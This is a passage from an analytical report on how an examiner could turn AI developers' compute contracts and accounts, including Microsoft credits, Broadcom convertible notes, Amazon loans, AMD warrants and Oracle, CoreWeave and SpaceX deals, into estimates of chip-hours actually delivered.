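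TechCrunch then reported that Microsoft credits cover much of the cost of training, while OpenAI pays for inference mostly in cash, according to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. All Global News' *OpenAI Microsoft Payment*, which repeats TechCrunch's report, attributes this to one source familiar with the matter, who tied the credits to Microsoft's investment. This sourcing puts the claim near the bottom of the examiner's ranking of evidence.

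Better evidence became available in June 2026, when Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI declined to comment on them, according to Quartz (2026). The accounts break down OpenAI's 2025 costs by type and show how much went to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the percentages in *OpenAI, adding it up*.

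| Cost in 2025 | Total ($ billion) | To Microsoft ($ billion) | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.5 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
| **Total** | **34.0** | **17.2** | **about half** |

OpenAI's leaked inference cost was larger than its entire cost of revenue in both years. In 2024 it was $3.77 billion against $2.65 billion, and in the first nine months of 2025 it was $8.67 billion against $7.5 billion for the full year. These figures make it hard to treat cost of revenue as inference and research and development as training, although Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion most likely refers to training.

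If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI records a good part of its inference somewhere else, most likely under research, because researchers run models to test them and to generate training data. Even if inference spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 only matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be $12.3 billion. That leaves at most $4.9 billion of Microsoft's $17.2 billion for training and everything else, which is less than half of the $10.59 billion.

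### The cash gap in the first half of 2025

The Financial Times noticed that the leaked inference costs did not fit well with what OpenAI had told its shareholders. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025 and burned $2.5 billion of cash. Those figures imply that it paid out about $6.8 billion.

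| First half of 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.3 |
| Plus cash burn | 2.5 |
| Implied payments | 6.8 |
| Minus inference on Azure | 5.0 |
| Minus revenue share, at 20% of revenue | 0.9 |
| Left for everything else | 0.9 |

That last $0.9 billion looks far too small to cover salaries, marketing, offices, other cloud providers and any training that OpenAI paid for in cash. OpenAI's costs other than Microsoft came to $16.8 billion in 2025. If a third of that fell in the first half, as a third of revenue did, those costs were $5.6 billion for the half. OpenAI paid $2.5 billion of its costs in that half in stock, which uses no cash, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*. That leaves $3.1 billion, about $2.2 billion more than the calculation allows.

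The delay between using computing power and paying for it explains part of the gap. The leaked figures show costs in the quarter they arose, but OpenAI's cash falls only when it pays. Microsoft generally gives customers 30 to 60 days. With 60 days, OpenAI would have owed about $1.0 billion for inference at the start of 2025 and $1.9 billion at the end of June, so it would have paid about $1.0 billion less than its costs for the half-year. With 30 days, the difference would be about $0.5 billion. Annual subscriptions paid in advance also affect the comparison, because OpenAI receives the cash before counting it as revenue.

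**The revenue share** may also have been smaller than 20% of revenue. According to the leak, OpenAI paid $0.45 billion in the first half, while the table assumes $0.86 billion. Using the leaked figure frees another $0.4 billion. TechCrunch's explanation is that Microsoft owed OpenAI about 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models, and the leaked payments are what remained after subtracting that amount. The audited accounts make this harder to believe, because they record only $303 million from Microsoft in all of 2025, less than this set-off would require for six months. The $303 million may exclude amounts the two companies had already offset against each other.

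Different definitions of inference can't explain the gap on their own, because moving inference from one cost line to another doesn't change how much cash OpenAI paid. But they do affect how to read the remark by TechCrunch's source. If "inference" there meant answering customers, OpenAI could have used credits for the inference its researchers ran.

Credits could plausibly account for the $0.8–1.3 billion that late payment and the smaller revenue share leave unexplained. That is 16–26% of the inference bill, so the source could still be right that OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. People familiar with the 2025 accounts also listed Microsoft credits among the reasons OpenAI's cash burn was so much smaller than its losses.

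This would require Microsoft to have provided enough credits. If inference in the fourth quarter matched the third, about 41% of the year's inference fell in the first half. The same share of Microsoft's $17.2 billion is $7.0 billion. Subtracting $5.0 billion for inference and $0.45 billion for the revenue share leaves about $1.5 billion, mostly for training. If credits covered all of that as well as the unexplained inference, OpenAI spent $2.3–2.8 billion of credits in six months. That is between a fifth and a quarter of the $11.6 billion that Microsoft had funded by September 2025, so it is possible, though OpenAI couldn't have kept spending at that rate for long.

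The leaked data could be wrong. The leaked inference costs of $8.67 billion fit within the audited accounts, since they are about half of what Microsoft charged for the year. The leaked revenue share looks weaker, because 20% of OpenAI's $13.07 billion revenue is $2.6 billion, and the leak shows only $0.87 billion by the end of September. Still, the cash gap is poor evidence against the leak, because ordinary assumptions about late bills and credits are enough to close it.

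### What a credit dollar buys

The examiner still has to convert credits into chip-hours, and OpenAI's cash price may not apply to credits. According to om.co, OpenAI is widely reported to get preferential rates on Azure. A contract might apply those rates to credits too, or charge credits at the list price.

A provider that receives shares in exchange for credits has a reason to prefer a high price. Suppose it spends $1.20 to supply a chip-hour and charges $2. A $1 billion credit then costs it $600 million, but it receives shares for the full $1 billion. If it charges $3, the same credit costs it only $400 million. A developer that is short of cash might accept a price in credits that it would refuse in dollars. The provider could also charge less if it wants to help a company it partly owns.

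Credits can also expire or be limited to certain services or regions, so a developer may have to spend them on older chips. If some expire unspent, an examiner who counts the whole grant as computing will overestimate what the provider delivered.

Using the wrong price per chip-hour can by itself cause a very large error. Credits worth $2.5 billion would buy 1.25 billion chip-hours at $2 each but 0.83 billion at $3. That 0.42 billion difference is about 95 times the 4.4 million chip-hours that 2,000 chips provide in three months.

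### How to find the credits

An examiner with both income and cash figures can estimate the credits by subtraction:

*credits spent = computing cost − cash paid − increase in unpaid bills*

For the invented $10 million contract, subtracting $4.5 million of cash and $1.5 million of late payment from the $9 million bill leaves a $3 million credit. If the developer had paid for some of the computing in an earlier year, the formula would wrongly count that prepayment as a credit, so the examiner has to subtract it too.

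The formula can't yet be completed for OpenAI. Its 2025 accounts give the cost ($17.2 billion, including any revenue share) and the debt to Microsoft at the end of the year (about $3.7 billion), but the published extracts don't include the debt at the start of the year or the cash OpenAI paid Microsoft. A public prospectus would normally contain a full cash flow statement and a note on non-cash transactions, which should narrow the estimate considerably.

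OpenAI's balance sheet is much less helpful because OpenAI rents its computing and owns few of the machines. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reported that OpenAI had no debt and spent $46 million a quarter on equipment and other long-lived assets. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged about $6 billion a quarter in the year to June 2026, about 130 times what OpenAI spent on those assets.

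An auditor can do better than subtraction by following the balance of credits itself:

*opening balance + granted − spent − expired = closing balance*

The investment agreement gives the grant's size and expiry dates, and Azure invoices show OpenAI's monthly spending and the prices it was charged. If the balance doesn't add up, there may be an undisclosed second grant. Microsoft's record of the services it still owes OpenAI gives a separate check on the closing balance.

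The examiner should not add the credits to OpenAI's $17.2 billion. OpenAI gave Microsoft a stake in return for its investment, so the computing OpenAI bought with investment credits should already be in its costs. OpenAI's cash spending is lower than its costs because it used credits for some of that computing.

Promotional credits may never appear as a cost, in which case the formula gives zero however much computing the developer used. The examiner has to find the missing chip-hours in invoices discounted to zero, or in usage logs requested from the provider, and add them to the total.

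## Account for computing paid for with shares, notes and warrants

Credits like Microsoft's are only one way for a developer to get computing without paying cash. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes from Anthropic instead of rent, and AMD is giving OpenAI shares in AMD as OpenAI buys its chips. Amazon releases investment money to Anthropic as new capacity arrives. These deals change which figures in a developer's accounts an examiner can rely on, but not how many chips the developer has.

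### Broadcom's notes in place of rent

Broadcom has worked with Google on several generations of the TPU, Google's AI chip, and leases TPU systems to Anthropic. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this rent with convertible notes. Rijo found that the agreement rules out any payment in cash, so Anthropic can't use the $42 billion for salaries or another supplier's bills. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it.

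No cash moves under these notes, whereas with an ordinary loan an examiner would see cash arrive from the lender and leave as rent. The table traces a hypothetical rent of $100 million for one quarter.

| | Anthropic pays cash | Anthropic issues a note |
|---|---|---|
| Rent cost reported for the quarter | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cash paid for computing | $100 million | nothing |
| Owed to Broadcom at the end of the quarter | nothing | $100 million |
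| Owed to Broadcom a year later | nothing | $109.3 million |

The reported rent is right either way. An examiner who relied on cash payments would miss the computing, and one who relied on the debt would overstate its cost by a growing amount, because the debt includes interest. If Anthropic drew the $42 billion evenly over a five-year lease, and no note fell due or turned into shares, it would owe Broadcom about $52 billion at the end, about a quarter more than the rent the notes covered. If Broadcom converted the notes into shares, the debt would disappear.

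Anthropic leases chips under more than one arrangement, so the examiner has to check which rent the notes can pay. The notes cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease. Cape Fear Advisors identifies Broadcom in the final prospectus as the owner of the equipment in a lease with about $125.2 billion of rent over five years. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, connects the notes to the same $125.2 billion. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion, 34% of that rent would not appear as cash payments.

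Anthropic also leases chips from the special purpose vehicle that borrowed about $35 billion to buy them. Broadcom guarantees most of the vehicle's debt, but the vehicle collects the rent, so the rent shouldn't be payable in notes. An auditor should still confirm that none of the $125.2 billion goes to the vehicle, because if some does, the notes would cover a larger share of the rest.

The missing third might also fall within a short period. If rent were spread evenly, it would come to $25 billion a year, so $42 billion would cover about 20 months. If the agreement let Anthropic issue notes as fast as rent fell due, its cash accounts could include no rent to Broadcom for more than a year while the chips ran normally.

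Anthropic probably hasn't started paying for computing with notes. It said in its prospectus that it didn't expect to issue any before its shares were listed in November 2026, so the notes can't explain a gap between its cash spending and its computing in the first half of 2026. They could explain one in later reports.

KSL reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account that secures the deal for Broadcom's benefit, and that it may have to add more. This deposit bought no chip-hours. A default would distort the spending record more, since much of the remaining rent could fall due at once and Anthropic might not be able to pay it with the notes. The examiner would then see a very large payment for computing that Broadcom had not yet provided.

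The interest rate matters too, because a supplier could hide a discount on rent in a low-interest loan. Broadcom doesn't seem to have done this. Semafor reported that investors arranging loans for the special purpose vehicle were discussing 8.75–9% for the part that rested on Anthropic's credit alone, and 4.75–5% for the part that Broadcom guaranteed. A 9% rate on the notes is close to what other lenders wanted from Anthropic. Broadcom also gets the valuable right to turn its notes into shares, so if anything the notes make the computing cost a little more than the rent alone.

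### Amazon's loans and the right of set-off

According to EconoTimes, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon had not converted about $6.2 billion of this into shares before the listing, because an ownership cap limits how much it can convert.

These loans carry no interest. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic would repay any that never convert in cash when they fell due. If Amazon preferred, it would instead deduct them from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon owes Anthropic money partly because it sells Claude models to its own cloud customers.

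This set-off is narrower than the one in the invented example at the start, where a developer subtracted its model sales from its computing bill. The exchange excludes Anthropic's bill for Amazon's computing, so Anthropic would still pay that bill in full. The missing cash is money Anthropic would otherwise have received.

An examiner who estimates spending by adding cash burn to revenue, the method used on OpenAI's first half of 2025, will get too high a figure if a cloud provider keeps some of the developer's revenue to settle loans. Suppose Anthropic earned $20 billion in a year and paid out $22 billion, while Amazon kept $5 billion of the revenue to settle its loans to Anthropic. Anthropic would receive only $15 billion, so its cash would fall by $7 billion, and the examiner would conclude that it had paid out $27 billion. If the examiner attributed the extra $5 billion to computing at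 $2 per chip-hour, the total would include 2.5 billion chip-hours that never existed, and Anthropic would seem to be hiding them.

Amazon is very unlikely to recover its loan through a set-off, because it would have to give up shares worth about 25 times as much. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on their year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the whole $6.2 billion converts into 1.84 billion shares, worth $152.8 billion at the listing price of $83.

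About 293 million of those shares were issued at the listing. The rest of the debt became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter as far as the cap allows. Amazon can waive the cap. Cape Fear Advisors lists conversion and cash repayment as the ways to settle these notes, so the right of set-off may have lapsed with the old notes, which an auditor could check by reading the notes.

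The notes have also distorted Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic records them as debt at their current market value, so it reports a loss when that value rises. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of that to the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. An examiner who added the loss to Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion would think it had spent $97 billion. Zinner puts its computing and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue, which is about $9 billion.

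### Investment released as capacity arrives

Amazon has also promised Anthropic up to $15 billion of new investment in $5 billion steps. Each becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon. In return, Amazon receives shares, or interest-free notes for any amount above its ownership cap.

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Zinner reports that access to the additional money depends on certain computing agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can put off the part tied to revenue.

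Google bought another $10 billion of shares alongside the public at the listing, which reduced the amount remaining under this offer from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. An examiner working from the October prospectus would still have the $20 billion figure.

Anthropic receives these investments in cash, so its payments for computing can still be traced in cash. The examiner should count only those payments, not the investments that fund them. Adding the $15 billion to the $110 billion that Anthropic has to spend with Amazon would overstate that spending by 14%.

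The milestones can even help the examiner. If Amazon paid out $5 billion in March 2027, Anthropic must have reached a capacity milestone by then, unless Amazon had waived it. Two listed companies would report the payment, so it would be hard to fake. The lack of a payment wouldn't show that Anthropic had missed a milestone, though, because Anthropic can reach one and not ask for the money.

An outside analyst also can't tell how much capacity a milestone represents, because Anthropic blacked out the capacity units in the published contract. An auditor with the full text could convert each payment into a minimum amount of delivered computing.

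AMD's investment in Anthropic shows how easily share purchases can mislead an examiner about when chips were delivered. AMD agreed in July to supply Anthropic with chips and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the chips were delivered and put into use. It then bought $2.5 billion of shares at the listing. Zinner reports that this purchase counts in full toward the $5 billion, so the first $2.5 billion of milestones will bring no new payment. An examiner who treated AMD's payments as a delivery record would place a large delivery in November 2026 and miss the deliveries that met those milestones.

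### Shares that suppliers give to their customers

In October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would buy 6 gigawatts of its chips and receive warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrants vest in stages, beginning with the first gigawatt and continuing as OpenAI buys more. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach a series of targets, the highest of which is $600.

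CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, issued OpenAI $350 million of shares when OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025. The shares were priced at $40 each, the same as in CoreWeave's public offering that month, and were worth 2.9% of the contract's maximum value.

Under US accounting rules, a seller that gives a customer cash, shares or warrants normally has to treat their value as a discount and subtract it from revenue, unless it is paying a fair price for something the customer supplies in return, such as advertising. The seller values shares and warrants as of the date it grants them. The customer generally subtracts the value of what it receives from the cost of what it buys.

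For Broadcom's notes and ordinary investment credits, the cost in the developer's income statement is the right place for an examiner to start. For AMD's chips, AMD's invoices are a better starting point, because OpenAI has subtracted the warrants from its reported cost, which should therefore be lower than the invoices.

### The effective price

The effective price of computing is what the developer gives up for it after counting any shares that change hands. Suppose a developer orders 250,000 chips at $40,000 each, for $10 billion, and the supplier gives it warrants worth $2 billion. The effective price is $8 billion, or $32,000 a chip.

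An examiner can find the number of chips from either price but must not mix them:

| Sum | Divided by | Chips | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion invoiced | $40,000 | 250,000 | none |
| $8 billion reported cost | $32,000 | 250,000 | none |
| $8 billion reported cost | $40,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 too few |
| $10 billion invoiced | $32,000 | 312,500 | 62,500 too many |

An examiner can easily mismatch the sum and the price per chip, because the sum usually comes from the developer's accounts and the price from a news report or a price list. The examiner might be looking for a project that used 2,000 chips for three months. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year, about 100 times as many as that project would use.

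Shares can also go from the developer to the supplier, so the full calculation is

*effective price = invoiced price − (value of shares received − cash paid for them) + (value of shares given − cash received for them)*

A developer that sells shares to its supplier at a discount can pay more for computing than the invoice shows. Suppose a supplier charges $10 billion, which is the going rate, but also gets to buy $3 billion of the developer's shares for $2 billion. Including the $1 billion discount on the shares, the developer has given up $11 billion. An examiner who divides the invoice by the going rate per chip-hour still gets the right number of chip-hours.

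A supplier can overpay for a developer's shares and recover the excess by charging more for computing. For example, it might pay $3 billion for shares worth $2 billion and charge $11 billion for computing that ordinarily costs $10 billion. The effective price is still $10 billion, but dividing the invoice by a going rate of $2 per chip-hour gives 5.5 billion chip-hours, when the developer received 5 billion. Both companies might like this arrangement because the supplier reports higher sales and the developer can point to a higher share price.

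To use the formula, the examiner has to know what the shares were worth, and for a private company even the two parties may not agree. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion before the listing, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion gap is more than a year's minimum spending under Anthropic's contract with Amazon.

A public share price removes much of this doubt. Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing: Google and Nvidia $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million. They all paid the public price of $83 a share, which is what the shares were worth, so the purchases leave the effective price of the suppliers' computing unchanged.

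The examiner also needs to value the securities at the right date. CoreWeave's shares rose from $40 to more than $160 within three months of its listing, which raised the value of OpenAI's stake from $350 million to over $1.4 billion. CoreWeave gave OpenAI a discount of only 2.9% on the contract, and the rise in its share price accounts for the rest of the apparent 12%. Similarly, Amazon's notes grew in value to $152.8 billion because Anthropic became more valuable, and it would make no sense to add that gain to the price of Amazon's computing.

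AMD's warrants are harder to value. All 160 million shares would have been worth $26 billion at AMD's share price just before the announcement, about $165, and would be worth $96 billion at $600. At the lower price, the warrants were worth less than $26 billion, because OpenAI might never earn some of them and a right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share. AMD also published no price for the chips, so the effective price can't be calculated from public figures. AMD has to estimate the warrants' value for its accounts, and an auditor could combine that estimate with the invoices to work out the effective price.

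### Ordinary supplier finance or circular deals?

Investors have argued a lot about these arrangements. Critics call them circular because a supplier gives money to its customer, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports that spending as sales. Demand for AI computing then looks stronger than it would if customers had to find the money elsewhere.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models, compete with it and now own about 28% of it between them. Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and potential lender, and expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing amounts to a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough to support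 it. Another analyst, Jay Goldberg, said Broadcom was having to follow Nvidia in using its balance sheet to help sell chips.

Defenders of these deals argue that suppliers of expensive equipment have always financed their customers. Aircraft and car makers lend to their buyers, and the aircraft and cars are still real. Epoch AI notes that outside investors lent $4.5 billion toward Anthropic's TPU systems without any guarantee from Broadcom, which suggests that they thought Anthropic could pay. Anthropic also earned $16.3 billion of revenue from its own customers in half a year, and it has publicly filed the main contracts with the SEC.

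Broadcom projects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year. If Anthropic drew the $42 billion evenly over five years, the notes would cover $8.4 billion of rent a year, equal to 7% of that revenue. If it paid a full year's rent in notes, they would cover $25 billion, or 22%. Most of Broadcom's sales would therefore not depend on lending Anthropic money, though the critics have a point about how much Broadcom depends on one customer.

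A spending reconciliation doesn't need to settle the argument over circular payments, because a chip delivers the same number of chip-hours even if Broadcom lent the customer the money to rent it. The payments do affect forecasts, because suppliers might never build some of the capacity promised for 2029 or 2030 if the financing stopped. An examiner should be careful about counting that capacity in advance.

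Whether the companies file their terms matters much more, and the defense is only partly right about that. The Rijo article lists what Anthropic blacked out of its contracts, including the price of each pod of chips, several conversion prices, the capacity tied to Amazon's payments and the revenue targets tied to Google's. SEC rules allow a company to leave out confidential terms that are not important to investors. An investor can probably do without the price of a chip pod, but an examiner needs it to calculate how many chips the rent covers.

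Even published terms can be hard to find. For months, analysts estimated Broadcom's guarantee for the special purpose vehicle at $30–31 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found the exact maximum, $29 billion, in Broadcom's quarterly report, in a note about events after the quarter ended.

The critics' worry does matter when the examiner decides whom to believe. Suppose Broadcom's logs were the main evidence of what Anthropic's leased chips did. If Anthropic had drawn the full $42 billion and a regulator then shut it down for hiding a workload, Broadcom could lose much of that money along with its largest computing customer. Zinner points out that there is no evidence of suppliers using their contracts to pressure Anthropic, and a company that falsified its logs would take a serious legal risk. Still, the examiner should want a second source with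 no money at stake, such as the data center's electricity meter.

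## Turn contract sums into chip-hours delivered: Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and the cloud minimums

To estimate how much computing a developer has received, the examiner has to work out how much of each contract sum pays for computing that the provider has already made available, then divide that part by the right price per chip-hour. This is necessary even if the developer pays for everything in cash, because many of the contracts in the register run for five to ten years and companies are still building many of the data centers behind them.

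### Oracle and CoreWeave sign contracts before they build

In *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, Scott (2026) still put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over five years. An even split would give $60 billion of computing a year from 2027, but the actual schedule is probably quite different.

Oracle had $664 billion of signed future business and expected 13% of it, or $86 billion across all its customers, to become revenue within a year (Mark, 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*). If Oracle delivered OpenAI's share at the same pace as the rest, OpenAI would receive about $39 billion of computing that year, a third less than the even split. Mark was writing in October 2026, so part of the difference may come from the months before 2027.

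Oracle was already supplying computing to OpenAI in 2026. In a statement dated November 20, 2026, Oracle said that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete and that Astra-6, an OpenAI model, was trained there. An examiner who assumed that Oracle's computing started in 2027 would enter zero for 2026 and miss the chips used for a frontier training run. When OpenAI announced its 4.5-gigawatt deal with Oracle in July 2025, it described that capacity as additional to Abilene, so Abilene may need its own row in the register.

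Oracle's next campus, Shackelford, had all its permits, and Oracle expected the handover of racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips within weeks. Shackelford counts as zero chip-hours until the handover. Most of Oracle's statement was about funding. Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed for the contract, and Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, links the claim to a sale of debt and shares earlier that month. The funding makes it more likely that Oracle will deliver in 2028, but it doesn't show what Oracle has delivered so far.

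CoreWeave publishes figures that show the size of the delay. In September 2026 it had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract and just over 1.7 gigawatts, or 37%, running, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A year earlier the share was 20%, based on the 2.9 gigawatts contracted and 590 megawatts active in Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*. CoreWeave defines its backlog of future revenue as subject to delivery and availability.

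Fortune (2025) reported that a late data center had moved the delivery schedule and expiry date of a CoreWeave contract but left its value the same. Suppose a developer signs a four-year, $4 billion contract that should start in January, but the building opens in July. The developer receives $500 million of computing in the first year instead of $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, the register would overstate that year's computing by 250 million chip-hours if it ignored the delay, about 57 times what 2,000 chips provide in three months.

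OpenAI's three CoreWeave orders are worth up to $22.4 billion. The first runs through October 2030, according to a CoreWeave filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. Spread evenly over five years, the three orders would come to $1.12 billion a quarter.

CoreWeave's revenue sets an upper limit on that figure. According to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), CoreWeave earned $3.66 billion in the quarter to September 2026, 30% of it from its largest customer. So it can't have earned more than about $1.10 billion from OpenAI that quarter, and it earned less if the largest customer was another company. CoreWeave doesn't name that customer, so an outside analyst can't tell whether it was OpenAI. The limit also leaves out any CoreWeave capacity that reached OpenAI through another cloud company.

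### Subtract payments made in advance

CoreWeave's customers pay for some computing before they get it. In the same quarter, advance payments on CoreWeave's books rose by $2.13 billion, and unpaid customer bills rose by $1.74 billion. Customers therefore paid CoreWeave about $4.05 billion in cash, 11% more than the value of the computing they received.

Early and late payments to CoreWeave mostly cancelled out overall, but they need not for any one developer, since one customer may prepay while another pays late. The difference between early and late payments could soon be much larger, because CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the following three months, roughly two and a half times its quarterly revenue. More than $3 billion of that related to infrastructure that was already running, so up to $6 billion may have been for infrastructure that wasn't.

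The examiner can correct for this by extending the formula that found the credits:

*value of computing delivered = cash paid + credits and notes used + increase in unpaid bills − increase in prepayments − shortfall payments*

Without the prepayment term, the examiner would count too much computing in the year of the prepayment and too little in the years when the developer used what it had prepaid for. An honest developer would appear to be hiding work at first, and later to have used more computing than it bought.

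### Minimums and true-ups

The last term in the formula comes from minimum commitments, such as those in Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The yearly averages in the table are from Sean, and the exit terms are from Zinner.

| Provider | Minimum | Average per year | If Anthropic spends too little | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion | it pays the difference, with some exceptions | only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
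| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion | it pays the difference, with some exceptions | only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion | it still owes the minimum | as above, and it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

Suppose Amazon's minimum applied separately to each year, at the average of $11 billion, and Anthropic used only $8 billion of computing in one year. Amazon would send a true-up bill for the other $3 billion, which would buy no computing. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic would have received 4 billion chip-hours. Dividing the whole $11 billion by the price would give 5.5 billion, an overstatement of 1.5 billion chip-hours, which is over 300 times what 2,000 chips provide in three months.

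Accrual accounting fixes the error caused by credits but not this one. A developer that expects to miss its minimum would ordinarily record the shortfall as a cost, so its reported computing cost would be too high as well. The examiner needs the provider's invoice, which should list the true-up separately from usage.

A dishonest developer could also use a claimed true-up to hide computing. If it had used the extra $3 billion of computing on an undeclared model, it could say the money was a shortfall payment, and its bank statements would look the same either way. The examiner should therefore check every claimed true-up against the provider's usage records.

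Amazon and Anthropic may compare spending with the minimum every year, or only over the whole ten years. If they compare only at the end, the $8 billion year would produce no true-up, and Anthropic could make up the shortfall by using more later. Ten such years would produce a $30 billion bill in 2036, and an examiner who didn't know it was a true-up would think Anthropic had suddenly bought an enormous amount of computing.

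### The minimums start small

The yearly averages show how large the contracts are, but they are a poor estimate of any particular year. Together they come to about $34 billion a year, or $8.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's amended prospectus gives a payment schedule for its longer-term commitments, which Cape Fear Advisors lists as $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. The schedule covers other suppliers as well as the three clouds, so the clouds' share for the last quarter of 2026 is at most $5.2 billion. Using the average would overstate that quarter's commitments to the clouds by at least $3.3 billion.

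Anthropic can spend more than its minimums, so it could have received the average amount, but its accounts for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that it didn't. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on short-term computing. That left $4.9 billion for all its longer-term suppliers, less than the $6.9 billion average for Google and Amazon combined.

Commitments for later years will be larger. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its $900.9 billion of commitments to fall before the end of 2030, which leaves about half for 2031 or later.

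Microsoft's contract shows why the start date needs its own column. Anthropic signed it in November 2025, but the minimum took effect in November 2026. Spreading the $44.9 billion from the date of signing would give Anthropic $5.9 billion of computing in a year when the minimum required it to buy none. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPUs (the kind of chip Nvidia makes) it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. If any were meant for Anthropic, Anthropic could cancel them, and the minimum would presumably fall.

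### SpaceX: a reduced fee, then a 90-day exit

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX start and end differently from its cloud contracts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described the agreements in June and October 2026.

| | June, from SpaceX | October, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
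| Full capacity | after a ramp-up in May and June | expected in December 2026 |
| Chips | about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia chips, number not published |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

During the ramp-up in May and June, SpaceX charged a reduced fee that neither company has published, so payments in those months are a poor guide to the number of chips supplied. Suppose SpaceX supplied 200,000 of the 325,000 chips for a whole month and charged $500 million. At the full-capacity price of about $5.27 per chip-hour, that payment would cover only 130,000 chips. The examiner would miss the other 70,000, which is enough to hide a very large training run.

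SpaceX was still adding capacity in the third quarter. Its Customer B, reportedly Anthropic, paid an average of about $1.68 billion a month, an amount between its June and October fees.

The exit clause makes most of the $120.5 billion uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the first agreement could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. If SpaceX charged the full $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic would owe four to six months of fees before it could leave, depending on how the fee is split between the agreements. That is $12–19 billion, or 10–15% of the headline total. The examiner should count SpaceX's capacity as firm only up to those exit dates and add later months as they occur.

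SpaceX can leave too. It told the SEC's staff in June that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The same chips could then appear in Anthropic's records for March and another developer's records for July. Anyone adding up annual totals could easily count them twice unless the examiner records a start and end date for each customer.

The total doesn't quite fit the dates either. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would reach $120.5 billion sometime between late July and early December 2029. If the agreements still ended in May 2029, as in the June terms, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion would go unspent. Either the end date has moved, or the "up to" attached to the total allows Anthropic to spend billions less.

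### How many chips does $3.1 billion a month buy?

An average month has 730 hours, so $3.1 billion a month is about $4.2 million an hour. Dividing that by a price per chip-hour gives the number of chips. SpaceX would be supplying 2.1 million chips at $2, the price in most of the examples so far, or 1.1 million at $4.

SpaceX's June terms provide a check on these prices because they include both a fee and a number of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.25 billion a month would pay for 856,000 chips, and at $4 it would pay for 428,000. SpaceX reported about 325,000 chips, which implies a price of $5.27 per chip-hour ($1.25 billion divided by 325,000 chips and 730 hours).

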